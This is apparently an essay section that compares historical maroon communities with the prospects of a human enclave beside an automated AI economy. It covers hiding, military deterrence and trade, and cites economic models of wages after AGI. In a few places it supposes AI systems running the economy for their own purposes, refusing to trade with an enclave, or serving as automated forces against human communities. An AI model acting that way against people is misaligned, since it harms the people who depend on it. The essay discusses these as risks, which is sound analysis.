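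There is no agreed minimum size for a community to last. A study of isolated Amazon villages, covered in Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above*, found three, each with no more than nine huts, that were in imminent danger of becoming too small to last. Many palenques were bigger but had few families.

### A refuge without a treaty

Written records contain little about maroons who hid well and left the plantations alone, but archaeologists can sometimes find traces of them. The Great Dismal Swamp, on the border of Virginia and North Carolina, once covered about 2,000 square miles. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Deep in the Swamps*, hundreds and perhaps thousands of runaways lived there between the seventeenth century and the American Civil War. No colony or state signed a treaty with them.

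The archaeologist Dan Sayers has excavated part of a 20-acre island in the interior. He found traces of seven cabins and believes that people lived there in freedom for ten generations. He explains in Humanities' *Impertinent Questions* (2015) that searchers could not use boats or horses in the thick growth, and that on foot they faced deep peat, sinkholes and armed residents. Sayers and three assistants once spent eight hours cutting through 200 feet of this growth.

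The islanders probably grew grain, and they made furniture and containers from wood and plants. They had no local stone, so they reworked arrowheads left behind by Native Americans until almost nothing remained. Charlie, a former resident later interviewed in Canada, described whole families who had never seen a white person. If he was right, these families were more isolated from white society than most palenques were.

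This may be the best example of maroons surviving by staying out of sight, but the evidence is thin. Everything Sayers has found would fit in a shoebox, he has excavated only 1 per cent of one island, and some historians remain unconvinced. The cabins and tools suggest that people used the island over a long period, but cannot show that the same families stayed throughout.

The swamp also became less remote. In 1763 George Washington and other investors formed a company to drain it and cut its timber. Enslaved workers dug canals, which slave-catchers could then use to get in. Maroons near the canals also found paid work cutting shingles. The interior community seems to have lasted until the Civil War, when its members left, presumably because slavery was ending. Loggers and farmers have since reduced the swamp to about a tenth of its old size.

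### Scott's theory of difficult land

In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott (2009) gives the most ambitious account of how people use such places. He studies "Zomia", the uplands from central Vietnam to north-eastern India, where about 100 million people live. He regards the hill peoples as maroons on a huge scale, whose ancestors spent two thousand years escaping slavery, taxes, conscription and epidemics in the valley kingdoms.

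Scott uses "friction of terrain" for the difficulty of moving through steep, broken or swampy country. A village can be close on the map and still be out of reach of an army that must find food on the way. Wet rice ripens all at once in permanent fields, so a tax collector or raiding party knows where and when to come. Cassava, yams and sweet potatoes ripen at different times and can stay in the ground until someone needs them. Maroons in the Americas also preferred these root crops. Farmers who clear small, scattered plots and then move on are also hard to count, tax or conscript. Rulers often left such people alone because their grain and labour were not worth the effort of conquering them.

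In Scott's most extreme case, a recent one, Karen villagers in Burma who fled the army's forced labour broke up settlements of 15 to 25 households into "hiding villages" of no more than seven. They planted tiny plots far apart and ate wild roots and leaves. To stay hidden, they gave up most of their schooling, trade, sport and religious ceremonies. Scott thinks people can live like this only for a short time, because a group needs at least several families to defend itself, protect its crops from animals, and cope with illness and bad harvests.

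Historians have disputed much of this. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), Victor Lieberman objects that there is little evidence of mass flight to the hills, except perhaps in central Vietnam. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), which summarizes his argument, also cites Borneo, where highlanders farmed shifting plots and spoke many local languages although no predatory kingdom surrounded them. Sadan (2010), reviewing Scott's book, complains that it treats very different states as alike and understates the hill peoples' trade and other ties. The British colonial army, for example, recruited most eagerly among the groups living highest in the Kachin mountains of northern Burma.

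These criticisms mostly concern why people lived in the hills and farmed as they did. They do less to undermine the claim that rough country and root crops made people harder to exploit. But that protection works against an enemy who wants food and labour, and an automated economy would need neither. If it wanted the land itself, growing cassava there would be no defence.

### What satellites and drones can see

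Scott warns that his analysis "largely ceases to be useful" after 1945. By then states had "distance-demolishing technologies", such as all-weather roads, telephones and helicopters. Satellites, drones and image-recognition software have since made remote land much easier to search.

Forest can still hide people, however. Brazil recognises 114 groups of Indigenous people who live with little or no outside contact, but has confirmed the existence of only about a quarter of them, according to GPS Daily's *Proof of life tracking elusive Amazon group to save their land*. Much of the proof still comes from searches on foot. In early 2024, staff of Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, recorded temporary shelters, signs of hunting and places where people had collected honey in the Massaco territory, according to Mongabay's *Calls for protection as new images emerge of uncontacted Amazonian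 tribe* (2025). Photographs that Funai released in January 2025 also came from ground expeditions, according to Brazil Reports' *Protecting the uncontacted* (2025).

People who clear land are much easier to find. South Africa Today's *Drone used to confirm existence of uncontacted Amazon tribe* describes a Funai flight that photographed huts and crops among felled trees and filmed two people walking, without anyone entering their territory. An earlier Smithsonian magazine article reported that satellite images are sharp enough for researchers to count houses and gardens and estimate a village's population. Monitors can also measure small changes. MAAP's *Expansion of illegal gold mining in the Xingu Basin* (2026) reports that miners cleared 4 hectares of forest in Brazil's Kuruaya Indigenous Territory in 2025. That is slightly more than the nine acres around the smallest villages in the Amazon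 study, although bare mining pits are probably easier to recognise than gardens.

Software is also reducing the work of looking through images. *Mapping Rio de Janeiro's favelas* (2025) tested neural networks already trained on large collections of ordinary photographs or satellite images. Both kinds gave encouraging results in detecting informal settlements and cost less to develop than traditional methods. This suggests that searchers will not need to build a system from scratch for every region. But a few huts under trees look very different from a crowded city district, so the study does not show that software could find a palenque.

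Today, a small group that moves often and lives mainly by hunting and gathering may escape notice, but a farming village probably will not. Hiding may be harder beside an automated economy than in the Amazon, because Funai looks for isolated groups to protect them, and Brazilian law forbids searchers to contact them. A hostile searcher with plenty of drones could keep looking for years without the local guides whose help made so much difference in the Guianas.

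### Living where nobody wants to come

A community that cannot hide may still be safe if nobody has a reason to visit. Puerto Rico attracted runaways from other islands partly because it had few plantations and kept much of its forest until the early nineteenth century. Dutch officials and missionaries lived in the villages of Suriname's Saramaka maroons after the treaty, but distance still helped the villagers keep their own institutions.

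Hiding can even make protection harder to get. Campaigners want Brazil to make its temporary protection of the Ituna/Itata region permanent, but Funai would first have to find undeniable proof that an isolated group lives there. People on the fringes may be better off if the stronger party knows where they are, provided it cares about them at all.

For an enclave, poor land in plain sight therefore looks more promising than good land that must be kept secret. But the land must still feed people, and it must stay unwanted. Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, reports that uncontacted Awá people in Brazil, who know how to live off the forest, asked the government for food, probably because outsiders were destroying that forest.

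It is also hard to predict which land an automated economy would leave unused. Sugar planters passed over land too steep, dry or wet for cane. Machines do not need fertile soil, but they might need minerals, cooling water or open ground for solar panels. An automated economy could therefore use a desert that planters would have found useless, and might leave a cloudy hillside with thin soil alone.

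### What a community could not make

Scott concludes that no maroon community seems to have been entirely self-sufficient. The Suriname maroons got salt from palm ashes and oil from palm kernels, and built their houses from timber and leaves, but they could not make manufactured goods. Even the Siriono of Bolivia, who gave up farming for foraging after epidemics around 1920, occasionally raided settlements for axes and machetes. The Dismal Swamp islanders, who used stone tools, came closest to doing without such goods.

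A community today would have some advantages over the maroons. It could bring books, seeds and a knowledge of hygiene, and would find far more scrap metal than they did. It could probably grow its food, build houses and forge simple tools. But it could not make computer chips, solar cells, modern batteries or most precision parts, because these need specialised factories and materials from many places. It also could not produce insulin, vaccines or a reliable range of antibiotics.

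Some of these shortages would hurt much sooner than others. A good axe can last for decades, and a solar panel for perhaps 25 years, although its batteries and electronics usually fail earlier. A community could stock up on such things and slowly fall back on simpler ones. But medicines expire, and someone with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without insulin. Without antibiotics and vaccines, more children would die, so women would have to have more children to keep the population steady. A community that wanted modern medicine would have to keep getting it from outside.

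## Armed deterrence

A village that a stronger neighbour can easily find may still survive through deterrence, if the neighbour expects to lose more by attacking than it would gain by winning. The weaker side does not have to be able to win. Maroons could not have conquered Jamaica or Suriname, but they could inflict losses on the planters that outweighed the value of defeating them.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence, denial and punishment. Denial makes an attack difficult, for example by fighting from cover in terrain the attackers do not know. Punishment hurts the attacker somewhere else, as maroons did when they raided plantations.

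By destroying a maroon community, planters could recover slaves, make their estates safer, reduce escapes and gain new land. They also had to consider how likely an expedition was to succeed and how long its effects would last. Even when an attack was worthwhile, a treaty might serve them better.

### The First Maroon War

The Windward and Leeward Maroons, in the east and west of Jamaica, fought the colony with only about 1,000 people between them. *After the Treaties* (Sivapragasam, 2018), a thesis that draws heavily on the records of Jamaica's elected Assembly, describes how they avoided open battle and ambushed the militia in the forested mountains. They also burned estates, killed settlers and carried off or freed slaves. The colony sent slaves known as "Black Shot" on its expeditions, and many deserted to the maroons.

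As the raids increased, so did British efforts to stop them. In 1730 two regiments of regular soldiers joined the militia and hired companies. According to deGroot and colleagues, Jamaica was poorly prepared to defend itself because it had the Caribbean's highest proportion of absentee landowners. In February 1734 the governor, council and Assembly told the king: "We are not in a condition to defend ourselves." The harm from Maroon raids went far beyond the property they destroyed. Planters were abandoning their settlements, slaves were continually deserting, and the insolence of others made the colonists fear a general revolt.

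The soldiers captured settlements but could not end the war. Nanny Town, the Windward stronghold named after the leader Nanny, changed hands several times. Sivapragasam found that Captain Dwarris, who captured the town, reported taking six people and killing two, although planters later wrote that the militia had killed hundreds of maroons there. Between 1696 and 1734 the Assembly passed 44 laws to deal with the maroons, and some estimates at the time put the cost of the conflict at more than £200,000. The fighting also kept settlers out of fertile land in the north-east.

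In 1739 Colonel John Guthrie captured the main Leeward town, but its leader, Cudjoe, withdrew further into Cockpit Country. Guthrie reported that most of the maroons were in places where his men could not gain an advantage. Guthrie had brought peace terms from the governor, Edward Trelawny, and Cudjoe accepted them after some hesitation. The Windward Maroons made peace soon afterwards. deGroot and colleagues write that by then the fighting had nearly exhausted everyone involved.

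The colonists did not know how close they were to winning. Decades later, Cudjoe told the planter Edward Long that when the colonists offered peace, his people were surrounded and starving, with their provisions destroyed. Long may have been glad to believe this, because white Jamaicans were embarrassed at having had to offer terms. But maroon oral history supports the account, describing people who ate raw food for fear that smoke would give them away. The maroons' deterrent therefore worked partly because the colony overestimated how hard it would be to keep fighting, and the colonists might have fought on if they had known how hungry Cudjoe's people were.

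### Suriname's repeated wars

In 1749 Suriname's governor, Mauricius, assessed whether fighting the maroons was worthwhile. *From Isolation Towards Integration* (de Groot, 1977) presents his reasoning. Each expedition cost more than 100,000 guilders. It destroyed a few villages and killed or captured a few people, but the maroons recovered within a year or two. The expeditions even showed slaves which paths led to the maroons.

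On these figures, an expedition whose effects lasted two years had to bring benefits of at least 50,000 guilders a year to cover its cost. If the effects had lasted twenty years, 5,000 a year would have been enough. The maroons' ability to rebuild quickly therefore protected them as well as their ability to fight did.

Mauricius proposed one giant expedition, followed by peace "sword in hand". Its thousand soldiers destroyed three villages and reached an agreement with Adoe, a chief with about 1,600 people. But members of the governor's council thought it too expensive to send thirty soldiers with the presents promised to Adoe, so they sent a few whites and twenty carriers instead. Zam-Zam, a discontented chief, had the whole party killed. When the presents didn't arrive, Adoe decided that the peace had been a trick and went back to war.

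Other maroons combined raids with offers of peace. In 1757 slaves on a timber plantation rebelled and joined runaways at Djuka Creek, forming a group of about 600. They took weapons, tools and women from plantations, but at each one they left a letter, signed by a man called Boston, saying they were ready to make peace. The colony was short of money and eventually agreed. It made treaties with the Ndyuka and the Saramaka, and then in 1767 with a smaller group, the Matuari.

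The Boni, a newer group of between 300 and 600 people, fought the colonists from 1769 to 1793. They turned their villages into fortresses and captured some of the colony's military posts. *Over de hertalingen*, from the Dutch national archive (Nationaal Archief), includes among its documents on these wars a report of a runaway's warning that the plantations furthest inland would soon be gone unless the colonists made peace. The nearest military post could send only six or eight men because most of its soldiers were sick.

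This time the colony did not make peace. It built a patrol road with military posts, almost 100 kilometres long, according to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Map of the Cordon of Defence*. It also formed a Free Corps of freed Black and mixed-race men, and bought slaves from planters for a second unit, the Black Chasseurs. In 1773 the Netherlands sent 800 soldiers under a Swiss colonel, Louis-Henri Fourgeoud, and more followed.

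Disease and exhaustion killed far more of these Europeans than the Boni did. Wikiwand's *Louis-Henri Fourgeoud* states that only 100 of 1,200 men survived, although that figure may not count those sent home sick. John Gabriel Stedman, an officer on the expedition, used the heading "Dismal Picture of Distress and of Mortality" in his *Narrative of an Expedition to Surinam* (1796).

Local soldiers did much to drive the Boni out of Suriname. According to Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Map of the campaigns of Louis-Henry Fourgeoud*, the Boni lost their hold on Suriname when their enemies found and destroyed their large villages. The Free Corps, a local force, did this alone in 1774 and 1776, and supplied a third of the force in a joint attack in 1775. The Boni then crossed into French Guiana. Peace with the larger maroon groups had made the campaign easier because the colony no longer had to fight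 them too. Mauricius had planned to divide the maroons this way, keeping peace with some while pursuing the rest.

### How colonies made attack cheaper

The 300-guilder bounties that planters in neighbouring British Guiana paid to Amerindian hunters were much cheaper. One of Mauricius's expeditions cost as much as 333 of them. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different colonies and decades. But the planters paid only for results, and the hunters took the risks in a forest they already knew.

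Rewards for information were less reliable. In 1717, Suriname offered 1,500 guilders to anyone who found the well-known maroon villages of Klaas and Pedro, but soldiers did not destroy them until 1730. The British had more success on Dominica, where they offered captives freedom in exchange for information after negotiations failed. A historian of Dominica cited by deGroot and colleagues reports that its maroons ranked second only to Jamaica's in organisation and discipline. They surrendered in 1814, after captives had revealed their hideouts.

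In the decade after Britain took over Dominica in 1763, sugar growing spread and the number of slaves rose from 5,872 to 15,753. The maroons could therefore do more damage, but the planters also had more to gain by removing them.

Palmares, in Brazil, had far more people than any of these communities. In 1678 its ruler, Ganga Zumba, accepted Portuguese peace terms, but many of his people rejected them and fought on under Zumbi. The Portuguese then hired Domingos Jorge Velho, a frontiersman whose private army included many Indigenous fighters. Much of his promised payment was land and captives that he would get only by winning. The capital, a fortified hilltop town, was a fixed target for cannon, and it fell in February 1694. Zumbi escaped, but a captured follower betrayed him, and soldiers killed him in November 1695. Its size and walls had helped Palmares defeat small expeditions, but they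 also gave the Portuguese good reason to send a large one and made the town impossible to hide or move.

Jamaica's Leeward Maroons faced a colony that needed soldiers from Britain, did not know how weak the Maroons were, and was losing patience. The Boni faced a colony with plenty of local fighters and a home government willing to accept heavy losses among the European troops it sent. The attackers' knowledge of the country and willingness to keep spending help explain the different outcomes. Fighting skill does not, since all of these communities had it.

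### The effect of automation

Suppose a stronger neighbour would gain 20 from destroying an enclave but lose 50 by attacking it, so the enclave is safe. Economic growth might later double the gain by raising the value of the enclave's land, and automation might halve the loss. The neighbour would then gain 40 and lose 25, and the enclave would no longer be safe.

| What changes | Value of winning | Cost of attack | Is attack worthwhile? |
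|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 50 | No |
| Growth doubles the value | 40 | 50 | No |
| Automation halves the cost | 20 | 25 | No |
| Both | 40 | 25 | Yes |

Neither change is enough alone, so the enclave might not notice the danger until late. If the value rose by 10 per cent a year and the cost fell by 5 per cent a year, an attack would become worthwhile after a little over six years, even if the enclave were as well defended as at the start.

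Automated forces would remove several of the obstacles that protected maroons. Machines do not catch tropical diseases or get tired, and they would not desert to the enemy as the Black Shot did, or mutiny as some of Suriname's Black Chasseurs did in 1805. The Netherlands had to find soldiers and ship them across an ocean, but a government that already owned an automated army might pay little extra to use it. Losing machines costs money, but it does not turn the public against a war the way soldiers' deaths can. An attacker could also use drones to see that a community was running out of food, which Jamaica's colonists did not know about Cudjoe's people.

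Machines would still break down, especially in wet forest, and they would need power and repairs. As Lo and Zhao note, copies of an AI share software, so one fault could disable many at once. Developers could also train military AI to refuse some orders, but only if the government giving the orders wanted this or couldn't prevent it. These limits could keep attacks difficult for a while, but a dominant automated economy would be well placed to replace lost machines and correct faults.

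Automation would also weaken people's bargaining power inside powerful states. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that states look after people they need. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, argues in a written summary that countries which educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies, but that governments will lose this reason to look after people once AI does the fighting as well as the work.

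In Suriname, the need for soldiers who could fight in the forest gave some slaves a way to win their freedom. But soldiers, like plantation workers, gain little from being needed if they cannot refuse to serve. An enclave's members would not serve in its neighbour's army, but the enclave could still benefit if that army's soldiers were reluctant to attack it. It would lose that protection if the army were automated.

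### What people could still threaten

In Mohseni's model, a given amount of damage matters less as the AI produces more. Deterrence is easier for an enclave than for humanity as a whole, because the enclave only has to threaten an attacker with more damage than its small territory is worth. But if that territory gains value as the economy grows, the damage the enclave threatens must grow too.

The damage people can do might grow with the economy. As sugar spread in Jamaica, maroons had more estates to raid and more slaves who might join them. An automated economy could likewise have more to lose from any interruption, particularly if many industries depended on the same few suppliers. But it could also keep spare capacity and repair damage quickly. In 1734, Jamaica's government most feared a rebellion by the enslaved majority, and an automated economy would have no such majority. An enclave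 that could rely only on its own members would pose a much weaker threat than the maroons did.

The losses that deter an attacker can be political as well as military. If people still directed the automated economy, a government that attacked a peaceful community could lose support at home or damage its relations with other states. Mohseni accepts that institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would suffer losses in a conflict, but only as long as those losses are large compared with what the AI can produce. He recommends that people preserve their ability to impose losses on AI. A national government might be able to follow this advice, but a small farming community probably could not do so on its own.

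### Threats that invite attack

A threat can also give the stronger side a reason to attack. In the last row of the table, the stronger side gains 40 from winning and loses 25 by attacking. Suppose the enclave could retaliate with 30 units of damage. If the stronger side is certain that the enclave would never strike unprovoked, it would lose 55 by attacking and gain only 40, so the enclave is safe.

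But suppose the neighbour sees a 50 per cent chance that the enclave will strike first. Destroying the enclave would then also prevent an expected loss of 15, which raises the value of winning to 55 and cancels the advantage. If a surprise attack also had a 50 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, its expected cost would drop to 40, and attacking would be worthwhile. At those odds, a bigger threat would not help the enclave, because it would raise the value of attacking as much as the cost.

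A threat deters best when it can survive a first strike and the other side believes the weaker party will use it only if attacked. Some maroon leaders behaved as if they understood the second condition. Cudjoe executed any of his men who harmed a white person without provocation during a raid. Boston told planters in his letters that the raids could stop. Raiding was still a dangerous way to bargain, because the increase in raids led Britain to step up the war in Jamaica.

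A changing balance of power makes these fears worse. Mohseni notes that a party losing strength may prefer to act while it still can. The stronger party can foresee this and strike first, even if neither wants a war. He cites the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues that people and AI are unusually likely to misjudge each other's strength and intentions, or to be unable to make promises the other can trust.

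Duvenaud expects something similar within countries. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, he says, states could not tolerate as much disruption as they do today. Wiblin suggests that people's strength as activists would then be the immediate reason they lost political freedom, and Duvenaud agrees.

An enclave that could only defend its own ground would give its neighbour much less to fear. In an encouraging early example from Suriname, a few hundred maroons on the Coppename River made peace with the colony in 1684 and never troubled it again. But they lived in forest that European soldiers could hardly cross, and forest would be a much weaker defence against machines.

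## Trade with an economy that can do everything better

Threats are risky for a weak community, which may protect itself better by selling its neighbours something they want, as many maroon communities did. Those communities also had to buy things they needed but could not make. An enclave beside an automated economy would likewise have to buy medicines and machine parts. To pay for them, it would have to find something to sell to an economy that could make almost anything better and more cheaply.

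### What maroons bought and sold

Maroons could make some goods only with difficulty or not at all, including salt, cloth, needles, metal tools, firearms and gunpowder. They stole many of these, but according to *Maroon Societies in the Caribbean* they also got a remarkable amount through trade.

According to deGroot and colleagues, the Cuban palenques' most successful trade goods were wild honey and beeswax, which they exchanged for clothing, gunpowder, weapons and tools. These goods suited people in hiding because bees need no fields and wax keeps well. Some palenques also sold surplus crops at market. The palenques traded with pirates, white farmers and merchants, sometimes through Black intermediaries on nearby plantations. The palenque of Bumba traded with Jamaica and Hispaniola through several small boat operators.

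Other communities sold bulkier goods. The San Malo maroons, who lived in the swamps around New Orleans, cut and squared cypress logs and delivered them to mill owners for substantial sums in cash, according to New Orleans Historical's *San Malo Maroons*. In Brazil, the people of Palmares traded cassava flour, palm wine and butter to tavern owners and small settlers for guns, powder, cloth, salt and tools. The historian Flávio Gomes told Pesquisa FAPESP that Brazil's maroon communities dealt with innkeepers, grocers and networks of merchants "the whole time", though scholars used to picture them as isolated strongholds that produced only for themselves.

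Maroons also traded with enslaved people, whom they met in town markets and on the plots at the edges of estates where enslaved people grew their own food. Some raids were arranged in advance. deGroot and colleagues describe plantation slaves who collected the things maroons needed and left them at an agreed spot, where the maroons then staged a "raid".

### Why colonists traded with their government's enemies

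A tavern owner who sold gunpowder to maroons kept all the profit, while the large estates bore most of the risk. Small farmers had few slaves or none, so they lost little when people ran away. They could also get cheap food from the maroons, and probably expected that maroons who traded with them regularly would not burn their farms. If one trader had refused to sell, the colony would have gained little, because the maroons could have gone to another.

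An enclave would benefit from similar divisions among its neighbours. If the automated economy consisted of many separately owned firms, one of them might sell antibiotics to a community that the government wanted to starve out. But a government with AI could watch payments and deliveries far more closely than any colonial governor could watch taverns. AIs trained to obey the law might also refuse sales that a tavern owner would have made. If a single AI system ran the whole economy and refused to sell, an enclave would have no one else to buy from.

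### Protection and dependence

Trade gave outsiders a reason to keep a maroon community alive. Officials in Brazil blamed the failure of many expeditions against Palmares on warnings from its trading partners, and the Spanish merchants who traded with Le Maniel also warned it of attacks. Trade also made raids less necessary. Palenque communities raided estates when they could not trade enough. In Suriname after 1750, a growing number of maroons needed more goods that only the plantations had, and their raids grew into guerrilla war.

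Maroons who bought gunpowder from colonists depended on their enemies' side for the means to defend themselves. Legal trade made them depend on officials' permission, which smugglers had not needed. AAIHS's *Freedom as Marronage as Anti-capitalism* quotes the fourth article of the Jamaican treaty, which let maroons grow coffee, cocoa, ginger, tobacco and cotton, raise livestock, and sell all of these to the colonists. Sugar, the colony's main crop, was not on the list. Maroons who brought goods to market also had to apply for a licence from an official, who could turn them away. In Suriname, after the treaties, the colonists introduced passes that severely limited maroons' right to approach the plantations.

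Maroons still needed outside goods long after slavery ended. Until the mid-twentieth century, men from Suriname's maroon villages worked for wages on the coast and brought back manufactured goods, according to *Runaway Slaves in Latin America and the Caribbean*. At home, however, their communities lived from gardens, hunting and fishing. Before the Dutch government abolished slavery in 1863, it pressed maroons to give up occasional work for regular jobs, and they resisted successfully. deGroot and colleagues credit their isolation, but having their own food must have helped them refuse bad terms, because people can hold out for a better price much longer when they are short of tools such as axes than when they are short of food.

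### How trade can benefit both sides

Planters had more workers and better tools than the maroons, and could have sent their own slaves to gather honey or grow more food. But each day a slave spent on honey would have taken a day away from sugar. The opportunity cost of a good is what a producer gives up to make it. The producer with the lower opportunity cost has a comparative advantage in that good, even if the other producer can make it faster.

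Suppose an AI system can make 100 tools or 50 baskets of food in an hour, while a person can make 1 tool or 2 baskets.

| Producer | Tools per hour | Baskets per hour | Opportunity cost of a basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 tools |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a tool |

The AI is better at making both, but it gives up 2 tools for each basket it makes, while the person gives up only half a tool. If they trade at 1 tool per basket, the person can spend an hour making 2 baskets and swap them for 2 tools, twice as many as they could have made in that time. The AI gets 2 baskets for 2 tools, when making them itself would have meant giving up 4. Both sides gain at any price between half a tool and 2 tools per basket.

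The gains would disappear if the AI were better at both jobs by the same factor. An AI that could make 100 tools or 200 baskets an hour would also give up half a tool for each basket, so it would have no reason to buy any.

### What the example leaves out

The person in this example needs food and somewhere to live and work. The AI will never pay more than 2 tools for a basket, so the 16 baskets a person can make in an eight-hour day will bring in at most 32 tools. Suppose the person rents a field, and a company offers the landlord 40 tools a day to cover it with solar panels. The person cannot match that offer even with everything they earn. They could still gain from trade if they had a field, but they can no longer afford one.

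If the person owns the field, the same offer makes them richer. They can rent it out for 40 tools a day and buy at least 20 baskets, more than they could have grown. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict whether the person will prosper or starve.

*Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that, for work in general, comparative advantage implies that human labour will keep some value but does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. A comment under Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AGI will not make labor worthless* goes further, arguing that if AI can do everything a person can and needs fewer physical resources, it will make more economic sense to produce more AI labour with the resources that sustain people.

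### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

The economics blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. His main reason is that AI needs computing power, which will always be limited, and human workers do not use any.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using the AI for engineering and letting the human see the patient creates more value. Smith adds that an economy made enormously rich by AI could pay such doctors very well.

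Many readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for a routine job will always mean giving up something better. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly expects demand for compute to grow faster than its cost falls. It estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before transistors reach the width of a carbon atom.

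They are probably right that compute will never be free, but AI can replace people while compute still has a price. Suppose there is so much compute that the best remaining engineering job is worth only $500. A human doctor and an AI engineer together produce $700, while an AI doctor alone produces $1,000. Total output is therefore higher if the AI sees the patient, even if the human then has nothing useful to do. Smith's argument holds only if valuable new uses for AI keep appearing as fast as compute grows.

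Smith also makes an exception for resources that both AI and people need. If AI owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel or even food. He compares this to agribusiness, which uses most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and to the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he describes this competition for resources as the real economic danger of AI and calls for some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

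He does not think the danger is certain. Chip factories become more expensive every few years even though energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. An enclave could rely on such help only if the government still answered to people and counted the enclave's members among them.

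### The cost of replacing a worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would determine pay after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He defines AGI as the ability to do all valuable work given enough compute. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing, so AI eventually takes part in all of it, but AI may leave some supplementary work to people.

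In this model, workers can't earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing a builder takes 10 units of compute an hour, and each unit could produce $3 of value elsewhere, nobody will pay the builder more than $30 an hour. People whose work is not automated earn less than the compute that would replace them is worth, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable. Wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

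The limit can also fall if software improves. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. If the cost of replacing the builder fell that fast, the $30 limit would drop to about $2.30 after one year and 18 cents after two. Replacing a builder would also require a robot, so the limit would probably fall more slowly.

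Restrepo still finds that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. He reasons that people could always set up a "no-AGI zone", work there as they did before, and produce as much as they used to. If a competitive economy employs them outside such a zone, they must be producing at least that much already.

This zone closely resembles an enclave. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects AGI to limit this problem by helping to expand supplies of energy and usable land. He calculates that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that total includes landowners' rents, so people without land could be worse off.

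### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts land into the model. Output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. Barnett treats AGIs as additional workers, so L can become enormous.

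Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 while capital and land stay the same, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall only to about half, and technology that doubled output would restore them. With these numbers, a shortage of land lowers wages much less than a shortage of capital would.

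Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages up for many years. But technology cannot improve forever, since even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once progress slows, each additional AGI makes land scarcer and lowers wages. In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needed to live, because workers died and labour became scarce again. AGIs could keep working for less than that, so wages could stay below subsistence. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

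Barnett does not predict mass starvation, because people can live on income other than wages. In *Life after work* (2025), an essay on an automation company's website, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to become much richer, partly through investments, even as their wages collapse. That is reasonable for people who own shares or receive benefits and can count on keeping them, but a community that has left the wider economy may have neither.

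Wages could also fall with little warning. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that automation will probably raise wages until it passes some threshold, after which they collapse. If so, the best time to buy land for an enclave would be while wages were still high, when few people would see a need for one.

### Are people like horses?

Horses kept a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, but that did not save most of them. Smith attributes this to competition for scarce resources. Horse feed became cheaper, but the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after horses became more valuable for other uses.

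Defenders of human work reply that engines were better than horses at nearly everything by a similar factor, which left little to gain from specialising. AI's advantage over people varies much more from task to task. AI may be thousands of times faster at arithmetic but only slightly better at repairing a roof. People can also produce more by operating new technology, which horses could not do.

Neither difference guarantees a living wage. A buyer only needs to know which option is cheaper for the job, and a factory can build robots much faster than a family can raise a child. Being able to use new tools helps people only while a person with the tool produces more than the tool alone. Horses, too, did well for a time after steam engines arrived, because railways created more goods to haul to and from stations.

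A stronger reply is that people, unlike horses, can own things. The profits from engines went to people, who had no reason to spend them on horses. If people own the AIs, they can live on the profits and pay one another for things they prefer to get from people. They can also vote for governments that protect them. So property and political power matter more than any particular skill, and an enclave might have little of either.

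### Things people want from other people

Some goods might keep a market because a person makes them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as an early candidate for what will remain scarce. This is work that people value partly for the human contact, and it could include care, teaching and live music.

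Restrepo doubts that the human touch always makes a job safe. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, is available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. For medical care, many people probably would not. But some goods consist of a person doing something, such as athletes competing in a race or a friend singing at a wedding. A machine cannot replace these people, even if it could run faster than any athlete.

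It is harder to say who would pay. AIs that run an economy for their own purposes might not care whether a basket was handmade, so the buyers would have to be people with money or AIs acting for them. If a million people owned nearly everything and each paid for the full-time work of 20 others, they would employ 20 million people, or about 0.25 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. That would do little for humanity as a whole, but an enclave of a few thousand people would need to win only a small share of the work.

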